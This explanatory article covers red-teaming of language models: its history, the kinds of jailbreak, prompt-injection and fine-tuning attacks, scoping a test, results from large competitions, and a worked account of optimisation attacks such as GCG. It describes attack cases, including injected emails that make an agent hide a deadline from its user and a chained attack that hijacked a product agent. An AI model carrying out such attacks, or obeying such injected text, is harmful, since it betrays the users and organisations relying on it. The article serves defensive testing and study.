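# Red-teaming language models before deployment: what it catches, and why optimisation-based attacks can escape it

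## Red-teaming and the attacks it is meant to find

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses and report them to the owner. The attackers may be employees or hired outsiders. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use red-teaming mainly to test their safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring customers' accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment and credits it with real success at finding vulnerabilities. It is much less clear what a developer can conclude when a red team finds nothing.

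### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the Prussian army. In 1812 it adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, kept the convention in its Cold War simulations, using red for the Soviet Union. Computer security had a similar practice by 1971, when the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against the Multics operating system. According to the CyberWire, a trade outlet, penetration testing is still based on the method in Anderson's 1972 report.

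Security practitioners distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, although the two overlap. In a penetration test, experts try to break into a particular system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes red-teaming as starting from a model of an adversary and mapping the weaknesses that this adversary could use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary similarly describes a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential attacker's capabilities against an organisation.

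*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed applying red-teaming to AI, but few people in the field took much notice until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers of models that posed serious national risks to share their red-team results with the government. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the order has since been rescinded.

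Majumdar and colleagues complain that red-teaming lost part of its purpose when it moved from the military to AI companies. Military red teams challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly probe a model they have already built. The complaint is fair, but attacking a more or less finished model is what providers generally mean by red-teaming, and even that is hard to do well.

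### What is different about a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software draws one using those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible inputs of only twenty tokens, and real prompts can run to many thousands. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but that does not make them harmless. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, treats attacking a model as a search problem, in which the attacker searches the possible inputs for a prompt that produces behaviour the developer tried to prevent.

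Repairing a language model also differs from repairing ordinary software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with a flaw that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the contents of the field as a command. A reviewer can read the code, confirm that every query is parameterised, and rule the flaw out. No equivalent check exists for a language model, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of tokens and only predicts the next token. Blocking known attack phrases is a weak remedy because attackers can endlessly reword them.

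It is also not possible to confirm a repair by reading the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's probabilities. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, warns that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they often can open-source code, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, without proof that they are secure. After a developer retrains a model to resist an attack, the main check available is to attack it again.

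The contrast with ordinary software can be overstated. Conventional programs also ship with undiscovered flaws, and SQL injection remained widespread for years after a fix existed. Reviewers can still inspect the ordinary code around a model and confirm, for example, that an email assistant has no permission to send money, whatever text it receives. David C recommends relying on such constraints because they can be verified.

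### Log-probabilities, loss and fine-tuning

Much of the later material relies on three more terms. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69 and that of 0.01 is about −4.6, so a value closer to zero means a more likely token. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole passage is the product of many small numbers, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

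Loss is a number saying how unlikely the model finds a given output; lower means more likely. For a prompt *x* and an output of *T* tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>T</sub>, the usual definition is the average

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a particular reply. The loss of that reply is about 1.54. If a reworded prompt raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.34. The model might still refuse both times, but the lower loss shows that the second prompt came much closer to producing the reply, which someone who read only the refusals could not tell.

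Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples after the main training is over. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss on those examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse requests, among other things, and some sell it as a service so that customers can adapt a model to, for example, a house style. Because a model learns to refuse through training, further training can remove its refusals.

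### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and fine-tuning attacks

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a cinema chain might instruct its chatbot never to reveal how a film ends. A customer asks for the ending directly, and the chatbot refuses. The customer then asks for a short scene in which two people argue about the film as they walk out of it, and the chatbot reveals the ending in the dialogue. The jailbreaks that worry developers have the same structure, but the refused material is dangerous.

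NIST gives two broad reasons why such inputs exist. Sometimes a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, as in the cinema example. In other cases the model can understand the input, but its safety training did not cover it, which may happen with a less common language. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It is far more serious than a trick that works once, because whoever has it can reuse it without more work.

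In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a model instructions that override those of the developer or user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model follows it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is in material that the model processes. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system, and the victim is the legitimate user, the recruiter. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system.

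Writers disagree on how to distinguish jailbreaks from injections. Lin and colleagues separate them by aim. A jailbreak is meant to produce output that breaks safety rules, while an injection is meant to hijack the task. NIST first considers whether the attacker is the user or a third party, and notes that a third party can plant a jailbreak in a document. The overlap causes few problems as long as a test report states what the attacker controlled and wanted.

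A fine-tuning attack misuses a service that lets customers train a model further. The cinema's supplier might let customers upload example conversations to adjust the chatbot's tone. A customer could upload several hundred in which the assistant gives away film endings, and the chatbot would then answer questions about endings without any clever prompting. Another version leaves the safeguards as they are and uses the service to gather information. For instance, an attacker might collect the loss figures reported during training and use them to build an attack on the original model.

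These attacks require different kinds of access. A jailbreak requires only the ability to send prompts, indirect injection requires control over something the model will read, and a fine-tuning attack requires some influence over the weights. A red team with only a chat window can test for jailbreaks but not for attacks through the fine-tuning service.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in how much they can observe. With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss would respond to small changes in the input. With black-box access the attacker sees only the outputs, as an ordinary chatbot user does. Grey-box access lies between them: the weights stay hidden, but the attacker receives some numerical signal, such as the log-probabilities of the tokens in a reply. (Usage varies here as well. NIST sorts attackers by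 how much they know about the system, and treats log-probabilities as a richer form of ordinary query access.)

A numerical signal matters because it lets an attacker compare attempts that all ended in the same refusal and see which came closer to succeeding. NIST therefore lists restricting such signals as a possible defence, though this also affects customers who want the numbers for honest purposes. Hiding the weights gives only partial protection, because attacks developed with white-box access to a freely downloadable model sometimes work on a closed one. Developers can give a red team more access than any outsider will have, which lets them test against something like the worst case.

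### Who produces the attack, and whether it changes

People write the attacks in manual testing, while software produces or sends them in automated testing. In a common automated setup, one model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule or a model. Optimisation-based testing is automated testing in which a program repeatedly alters an input and keeps the changes that raise a score.

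Whether a test is static or adaptive is a separate matter. A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks, which testers run unchanged against each new system. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the particular target and its defences behave. People tend to assume that manual work is adaptive and automated work static, or else that anything with an optimiser in it must be adaptive. All the combinations occur:

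| Source of the attack | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Works down a list of last year's prompts | Reads each refusal and rewrites the next prompt |
| A model that writes prompts | Writes a batch in advance, which a script sends unchanged | Takes the target's replies as input and tries again |
| An optimiser | Replays strings that it found against an older model | Searches against this target with its filters switched on |

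Crescendo, an attack described by NIST, has already moved from the first row to the second. It starts with innocuous questions and works towards the forbidden one over several turns. People first carried it out by hand, and researchers later automated it with another language model. Both versions are adaptive because they choose each step based on the target's previous answer. By contrast, AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, stays the same however a target responds.

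Red-teaming can adapt to the system under test, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key advantage over benchmarks, the standard tests that every model takes in the same form. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automation has made this boundary less clear. A company that sends a fixed list of prompts to its model every night may well call this automated red-teaming. Such a list is useful for catching the return of an old weakness, but it is poor evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who reads its refusals and adapts.

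Testers usually summarise results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attack achieved its goal. These two measures can differ widely. If a team tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, the ASR is 5% of attempts but 50% of test cases. The ASR also depends on how success is judged. Lin and colleagues found that some researchers checked for stock phrases of apology, while others used a language model as the judge.

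### A found attack and a failed search

Once someone has reproduced a successful attack, it proves that the model can produce output its developer meant to prevent, however many earlier tests came back clean. A search that finds no attack does not prove that none exists. If a tester tries 200 prompts on the cinema chatbot and none gets it to reveal an ending, there may be no prompt that works, or the tester may not have tried the right one.

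*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers how test results change the odds that a model can produce some harmful output under at least one method of attack. If a testing procedure raises false alarms with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies those odds by 1/ε, or by 20 when the false-alarm rate is 5%. When the harmful output is rare, a clean result leaves the odds roughly unchanged, however many prompts were tested.

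A single successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but says little about how often users would run into it or how much harm would follow. The judge may also have been wrong, which is why reproducing the result matters. A failed search is informative when the question is how often a model misbehaves and the misbehaviour is common. Kaur calculates that, in deciding between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts with no harmful replies carry 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 prompts with exactly one. The difference in value between a successful attack and a failed search matters most when harmful replies are rare and one is enough to matter, as with a universal jailbreak for dangerous knowledge.

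The value of a failed search also depends on how likely it was to find a flaw if one existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools among the factors that affect the outcome. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could achieve, and that a result describes the model at one moment, before new attacks appear. A report that no flaws were found is therefore incomplete without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and how much they can spend.

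## Setting the scope and testing by hand

Before testing starts, planners must decide which attackers to imitate, what those attackers can access, which version of the model to test and how long to spend. Each choice rules out some findings. There is no standard practice yet, but *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* offers planners a bank of questions, and two companies have described their own procedures in detail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company works with outside testers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's in-house team. Companies' accounts of their own work are good evidence of how an exercise runs, but weaker evidence of how much it catches.

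### Which attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planners to start with the damage and work backwards to whoever could cause it. Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. If the damage is that the user clicks a malicious link, the attacker is a scammer who sends an email with a hidden instruction and never opens the assistant. A team that started with a list of known jailbreaks would type them into the chat window, imitating a hostile user instead of the scammer.

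Working backwards also saves effort. If a small model can't read base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, there is little point in testing it with base64-encoded attacks. The same model needs closer attention when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories.

Some harm involves no attacker, so testers who imitate only adversaries will miss it. Microsoft's testers have also played users who are grieving or who mention self-harm, to see how a chatbot responds. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to give harmful content to an innocent user than to someone who worked to extract it.

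The attacker's skill and budget are harder to settle. Microsoft's team recommends simple techniques first, because real attackers mostly write prompts by hand and rarely use methods that need a model's gradients. It explains that most models are easy to jailbreak, so attackers don't need methods that take more effort. But once a developer has blocked the simple methods, an attacker with enough at stake has a reason to try harder ones, and a red team that kept to simple prompts will not have tested for them. It is reasonable to assume an amateur attacker when a chatbot's worst output would be an embarrassment, but not when the model might help someone make a biological weapon.

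### Which surfaces

An attack surface is a route by which an attacker's material can reach the system. For a language model, the usual ones are the chat window, the tools it can use, the files and images it reads, the programming interface (API) that customers' software calls, and the fine-tuning service if there is one.

The chat window is the easiest surface to test, but results there do not carry over reliably to others. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused requests for illegal content typed in the text box but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. Tools add risk because they let the model act as well as write. In another Microsoft operation, testers used one injection to discover the names of internal functions and a second to make the model write a script that called them. The script extracted private user data,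 but someone testing only the chat replies would have seen at most an odd answer.

The weakness may also lie in ordinary software around the model. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought that other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. The team then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. People who only write prompts would probably have missed the software flaws, and conventional penetration testers might have dismissed them as harmless.

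Every extra surface takes hours from the others. Leaving one out can be the right decision, as long as the plan records the omission.

### Which version, with which safeguards

Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions that a developer can give to testers.

| Version | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | Shows what the model can do, early enough to influence its training | Says little about the product, and may understate the finished model's abilities |
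| Before release, some safeguards | Tests the model's refusals | Filters and monitoring around the model |
| Before release, model and system safeguards | Tests most of the defences before users arrive | Often the enforcement of policy and the response to detected misuse |
| Released product | Tests everything that an attacker would face | Any chance to fix a flaw before users meet it |

Testing an early version gives the developer time to act on the results, but they may be obsolete by release. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. Testing once early and once close to release would cover more than testing twice at either stage.

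Testing with every safeguard on shows what a customer could achieve today, but one layer of defence can hide weaknesses in another. If an input filter blocks every prompt, testers don't learn whether the model would have refused, and a later change to the filter may expose a weakness in the model. Turning safeguards off lets testers examine each layer, but their success rate then overstates the danger of the product.

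The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested both the separate parts and the whole product when it examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025. OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" models (which lack some of the usual guardrails), switched off chosen safeguards, and suspended the system that bans accounts. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems. Its tests of the whole product also exposed configuration errors that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, which tests of the separate parts could easily have missed.

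Towards the end of testing, evading all the safeguards required sophisticated techniques, and developing these attacks set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably catch an outsider who tried the same thing, leading to a ban. This is less reassuring if the attacker can spread the work over many accounts.

### What testers know, and how long they have

OpenAI also gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of its monitoring models, which is the reasoning they write before reaching a verdict. This let testers see why an attempt had failed, which an outsider could not do. OpenAI points out that malicious users would find some of the safeguard failures that testers found much harder to discover. Testers who know nothing about the defences simulate an ordinary attack more realistically, but they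 may spend most of a short exercise learning what a patient attacker would work out anyway. Inside information partly makes up for a red team having only weeks, when attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale.

Testers can't easily tell when to stop. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, over three campaigns. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) plots successes against attempts for a three-week public competition, and the lines are roughly straight. Participants were still succeeding at about the same rate when the competition closed, so there were still flaws to find. A two-week exercise that ends on schedule gives even less reason to think that none remain.

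### From recruitment to repair

Developers choose red teamers according to the risks they want to test. OpenAI gave priority to expertise in natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, but experience with misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. Staff usually test first because they know the system, and outsiders then bring expertise and some independence. The data company Scale AI used prompts from ten full-time red teamers for *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard it retired in January 2025. They had passed three rounds of interviews, which included take-home quizzes and live attempts to get harmful replies from open models. Their backgrounds ranged from chemistry to creative writing because Scale AI wanted people who would approach a model in different ways.

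The briefing describes the product, its known safeguards, the risks that matter most and the format for recording results. Organisers can give testers open instructions to search for unfamiliar risks, or assign topics to check known ones. Testers also need a warning about disturbing material and permission to stop. Practice helps too. Scale AI's team practised with 212 prompts on models outside the evaluation.

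A tester guesses how the system might fail, tries a prompt, reads the reply and changes the next prompt accordingly. The interface affects which failures testers find. The ordinary product is closest to real use, an API allows testers to run scripts, and a purpose-built platform can show several replies to one prompt side by side. Replies vary at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when the model generates another reply. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, showed their testers two replies at every turn for this reason.

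For each finding, OpenAI's testers typically log the full exchange, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. A useful log also records the model version, the settings and the safeguards in force, which anyone repeating the attack will need. It should include failed attempts too, so that the team can report how much it tried as well as what it found.

Next, someone has to reproduce the finding. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against the same models, and many failed the second time. Reruns did comparatively well on the Claude and GPT models, but even there the success rate was reported only as "at least 50%". It is better to repeat an attack twenty times and record how many attempts succeed than to write "confirmed". An attack that works once in twenty tries is still a finding, because an attacker can also retry.

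Grading the results is difficult. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 sampled conversations on a five-point scale, and compared these ratings with the attacker's own. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. Scale AI used a second rater for every response, and required three specialists to agree before it classed one as highly harmful. Expertise matters as much as the number of raters. The crowdworkers in Ganguli's study asked for instructions for making bombs and drugs, and neither they nor the researchers could necessarily tell whether the answers would work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge simple matters such as hate speech but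 were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

Finally, the findings go to the people who can fix the problems. At OpenAI, staff first check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if none does, decide whether to write one. At Microsoft, the red team reports risks and the product teams develop the remedies. Fixes need a new round of attacks because they may fail or create other weaknesses. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI met with OpenAI about once a week and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining the classifiers that detect misuse, and UK AISI then attacked again. Developers can also keep the successful prompts and run them automatically against later versions, though this has the same limits as any static test set.

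### What the large exercises found

For the study by Ganguli and colleagues, carried out before ChatGPT existed, Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion weights. Anthropic asked them to make the assistant behave badly and suggested a few topics, but did not define harm. The crowdworkers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful.

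Only the models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer, became harder to break as they grew larger. The hardest to break was a system that generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful, partly because its replies were evasive. One result supports using human attackers rather than fixed tests. In earlier work with static prompts, Anthropic had found that starting a model's input with examples of good behaviour made the model less toxic, but doing so made no discernible difference against people who adapted their attacks.

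The data also had gaps. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers, who were paid by the task, repeatedly filled in the same template for insults. The models had been trained on computer code, but nobody tried to get malicious code from them. Anthropic's own staff got harmful replies by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that the researchers did not find among the crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts.

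Later competitions tested agents, which are models that use tools and carry out several steps of a task on their own. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest held in March and April 2025, with 22 models, 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Participants got every model to produce every behaviour the organisers had targeted. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, lists five people tied for first place with 924 distinct successes each. If each success stands for one pairing of model and scenario, those five succeeded on 924 of the 968 possible pairings.

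Indirect injections succeeded in an average of 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. This comparison was not controlled, because one category of goal had no indirect attacks. However, the gap was wider within the single category of forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. A red team that tests an agent only through its chat window is therefore likely to miss the agent's greatest weakness. An automated system judged the entries first, and participants could appeal to human experts at the British and American institutes.

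Dziemian and colleagues limited their competition to indirect injection and made success harder. An attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model checked the reply for signs of it.

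The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded in 8,648, about 3.2%. Among the 13 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have newer successors. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that worked through tools such as shopping or medical software (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and agents that wrote code (2.5%). The drop from the earlier 27.1% to 3.2% is not evidence that injection had become much harder, because the models, the denominators and the definition of success all differ.

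Participants could see the whole conversation their text would go into, and knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know so much, and Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That seems to understate the models' vulnerability, because the rates average over everyone who entered, including beginners and people trying out ideas, and a skilled attacker would succeed more often than the average.

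The strongest attacks came from very few people. One participant wrote a family of 63 closely related attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the competition might have missed its most general finding, and a company that hires ten testers is far less likely to include someone like that. Attacks that beat a robust model also tended to work on weaker ones. The 44 that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions are particularly useful for models that already resist known static attacks.

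### What people do well, and what limits them

Human testers notice failures that nobody had thought to test for. Outside testers of GPT-4o, OpenAI's speaking model, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI had no test for this and wrote one afterwards. Human testers can also imagine what someone might build around a model. Microsoft's team connected a jailbroken model to speech software and produced an automated telephone-style scammer. Testing the model's replies one at a time would not have shown this risk.

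Social framing is another strength of testing by hand. In the injection competition, the most successful strategies included planting false reasoning for the model to adopt, and promising rewards or threatening punishment. The best of them succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, not far above the overall rate of 3.2%, so much of the skill probably lies in fitting a strategy to a particular product and task. That would also explain why a few individuals did so much better than the rest.

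Time is the most obvious limit on testing by hand. Anthropic's crowdworkers could complete at least ten short conversations an hour, but attacks on a product with tools take longer. As models become more robust, each successful attack takes more hours, and fewer people know enough to judge the output.

Language also limits what a team can test, because its members cannot properly judge replies in a language none of them speaks. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, note that most testing is in English. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well. But all four languages have plenty of written text, and the result may not hold for languages with little.

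Testers also share habits. They read the same forums, learn on the same models and reuse whatever worked last time, so a second team of similar people may add less than the first did in the same number of hours. Fatigue makes this worse. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an adversary and reading harmful content can reduce productivity and cause psychological harm. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly enjoyed the work, though they chose their own topics and could avoid any that upset them.

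A person testing through a chat window cannot see the model's log-probabilities, which would show whether a refused prompt came close to working, so they may drop the more promising of two prompts.

### A scope sheet for an email assistant

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that summarises a user's email, searches the mailbox, opens attachments and sends replies. Business customers can also call the model through an API, which returns log-probabilities, and can fine-tune it on their old correspondence. The company most fears that private mail will reach a stranger or that a customer will turn the model into a tool for fraud. It therefore needs to imitate two attackers: a stranger who can email the user, and a paying customer with bad intentions.

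The company hires four testers for ten working days. Each spends six hours a day probing the model, for a total of 240 hours. The testers get the version intended for release and a description of its defences. All the safeguards are on in the first week, and in the second the company switches off the input filter for some sessions. The table shows how the hours are divided.

| Surface | Outputs only (black-box) | Numerical signal (grey-box) | Weights and gradients (white-box) |
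|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Filled, 50 hours | Empty | Empty |
| Incoming email | Filled, 80 hours | Empty | Empty |
| Attachments and images | Partly filled, 30 hours, English only | Empty | Empty |
| Search and sending tools | Filled, 50 hours | Empty | Empty |
| API | Partly filled, 20 hours of hand-written prompts | Empty, although customers receive log-probabilities | Empty |
| Fine-tuning service | Barely filled, 10 hours on the upload checks | Empty, although customers may see training figures | Empty |

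"Filled" means only that competent people made a serious attempt. At ten attempts an hour, the 80 hours on incoming email allow for about 800 attempts. If 0.5% of them succeeded, as against Opus 4.5 in the competition, the testers could expect around four successes. They could easily find none, because only about a third of the competition's scenarios produced any successes against that model, and the testers have time to try just a few scenarios in two weeks.

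The white-box column is the easiest to justify leaving empty, because neither attacker has the model's weights. The company's own engineers could still test with the weights, but that testing should be done with software rather than by four people typing prompts.

The empty grey-box cells are more worrying, because customers do receive log-probabilities through the API. The testers can see them too, but they cannot compare thousands of slightly different prompts by hand. This gap also makes the testing of incoming email less complete than it looks. A fraudster could open a customer account, use the log-probabilities to refine a piece of text, and then send that text to someone else's assistant in an ordinary email. The 80 hours spent on incoming email covered only strangers who write by intuition.

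Ten hours on the fine-tuning service are enough to see whether the upload checks reject an obviously harmful file, but not to learn what a careful customer could train the model to do or what the training figures might reveal. If the company can pay for a third week, it should use it to test the fine-tuning service and the API's numerical output, with people who can write software to do so. Another week in the chat window would mostly repeat what the testers have already tried.

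## How optimisation attacks search, and why people miss what they find

Filling the empty grey-box cells in the plan for the email assistant requires software, which can compare thousands of prompts without needing to understand them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes optimisation attacks as a loop of four steps. A program proposes some inputs, scores each one, selects the best, and updates how it proposes the next ones. It repeats the loop until an input works or the budget runs out.

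A tester at a chat window follows much the same loop, and Nasr and colleagues count human red-teaming as one version of it. But the tester has to judge by impression whether the last refusal sounded a little weaker, and gets through perhaps a few dozen prompts in an hour. An optimiser usually has a numerical score for every proposal and can try hundreds of thousands.

### What the search minimises

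In the simplest case, the attacker picks an output and looks for the text that makes the model most likely to produce it. Using the loss defined earlier, the task is to find the *x* that minimises

loss(*x*) = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *r*, *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>).

Here *x* is the text the attacker may change. The rest of the model's input, including the request, is *r* and stays fixed. As before, *p* is the model's probability for each token, and the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>T</sub> now make up the target output. The sign Σ adds up the logarithms for all *T* tokens. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the target.

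*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which looks for text that makes the model start its reply by agreeing to the request and repeating it. For the cinema chatbot, the target might be "Sure, here is how the film ends". A model that has started like this tends to continue in the same way, since each new token depends on the ones before it. GCG targets only the opening rather than a complete harmful answer, because many other wordings of the answer would serve the attacker equally well and every request would need its own answer. The target repeats the request because text that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make a bare "Sure" likely, without getting the model any closer to revealing the ending.

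A low loss on the opening of a reply does not guarantee a full answer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) hardened a model and ran GCG against it. The model often began to comply, then backtracked and refused. An optimiser would record a very low loss for such an attempt, so someone still has to judge the whole reply.

### A search over five words

Suppose an attacker adds three words to a question about the film's ending, choosing from *lamp*, *river*, *seven*, *under* and *violin*. To keep the arithmetic short, the target is the single word "Sure", and the only other likely opening is "Sorry". The software always picks the more likely of the two. The loss is −log *p*("Sure"). In each round, the program proposes four strings, each changing one word of the current one, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. All the values are invented.

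| Round | Proposals and their losses | Kept | Probability of "Sure" | Visible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | lamp lamp lamp 3.91 | lamp lamp lamp | 2% | Refusal |
| 1 | river lamp lamp 3.51; lamp seven lamp 3.00; lamp lamp under 4.61; lamp violin lamp 4.02 | lamp seven lamp | 5% | Refusal |
| 2 | river seven lamp 2.53; lamp seven violin 1.90; under seven lamp 3.22; lamp seven river 2.81 | lamp seven violin | 15% | Refusal |
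| 3 | under seven violin 1.20; lamp river violin 2.66; seven seven violin 2.04; lamp seven seven 2.53 | under seven violin | 30% | Refusal |
| 4 | under seven river 1.61; under violin violin 0.51; river seven violin 1.51; under lamp violin 2.30 | under violin violin | 60% | The ending |

The program tried 17 of the 125 possible strings. The loss fell in every round, but the reply changed only in the last one. Someone who saw only the replies would have had no reason to prefer "under seven violin" to "lamp lamp lamp". (Real chatbots usually draw their words at random, so repeated tries would have given some hint of progress by round 3.)

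Putting *violin* in second position made the loss slightly worse in round 1, but the same change led to success in round 4. A word's effect depends on its neighbours, so the program cannot score words separately and combine the best ones. It can also get stuck on a string that no single swap improves. The usual remedies are to start again from a different string or occasionally accept a slightly worse one.

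### Where the proposals come from

Real attacks differ mainly in how they make proposals, which in turn depends on what the attacker can see.

| Method | Signal it needs | What the attack text looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided substitution | Weights and gradients | Mostly gibberish |
| Random search | Log-probabilities | Gibberish, often after a hand-written passage |
| Search led by a language model | Replies and a judge's score | Ordinary prose |
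| Reinforcement learning | Replies and a judge's score, many times over | Ordinary prose, often repetitive |

GCG belongs to the first row. For every position in the attack text, it uses the gradient to estimate how swapping in each token in the vocabulary would change the loss, all at once. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist 256 tokens for each position. With 20 positions, that gives 5,120 possible swaps. GCG draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, keeps the best and starts again.

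The details of the search greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. An older method called AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, but it chooses one position before comparing replacements. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of trials to make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, produce each of 100 exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt produced 25 of them and GCG produced 88.

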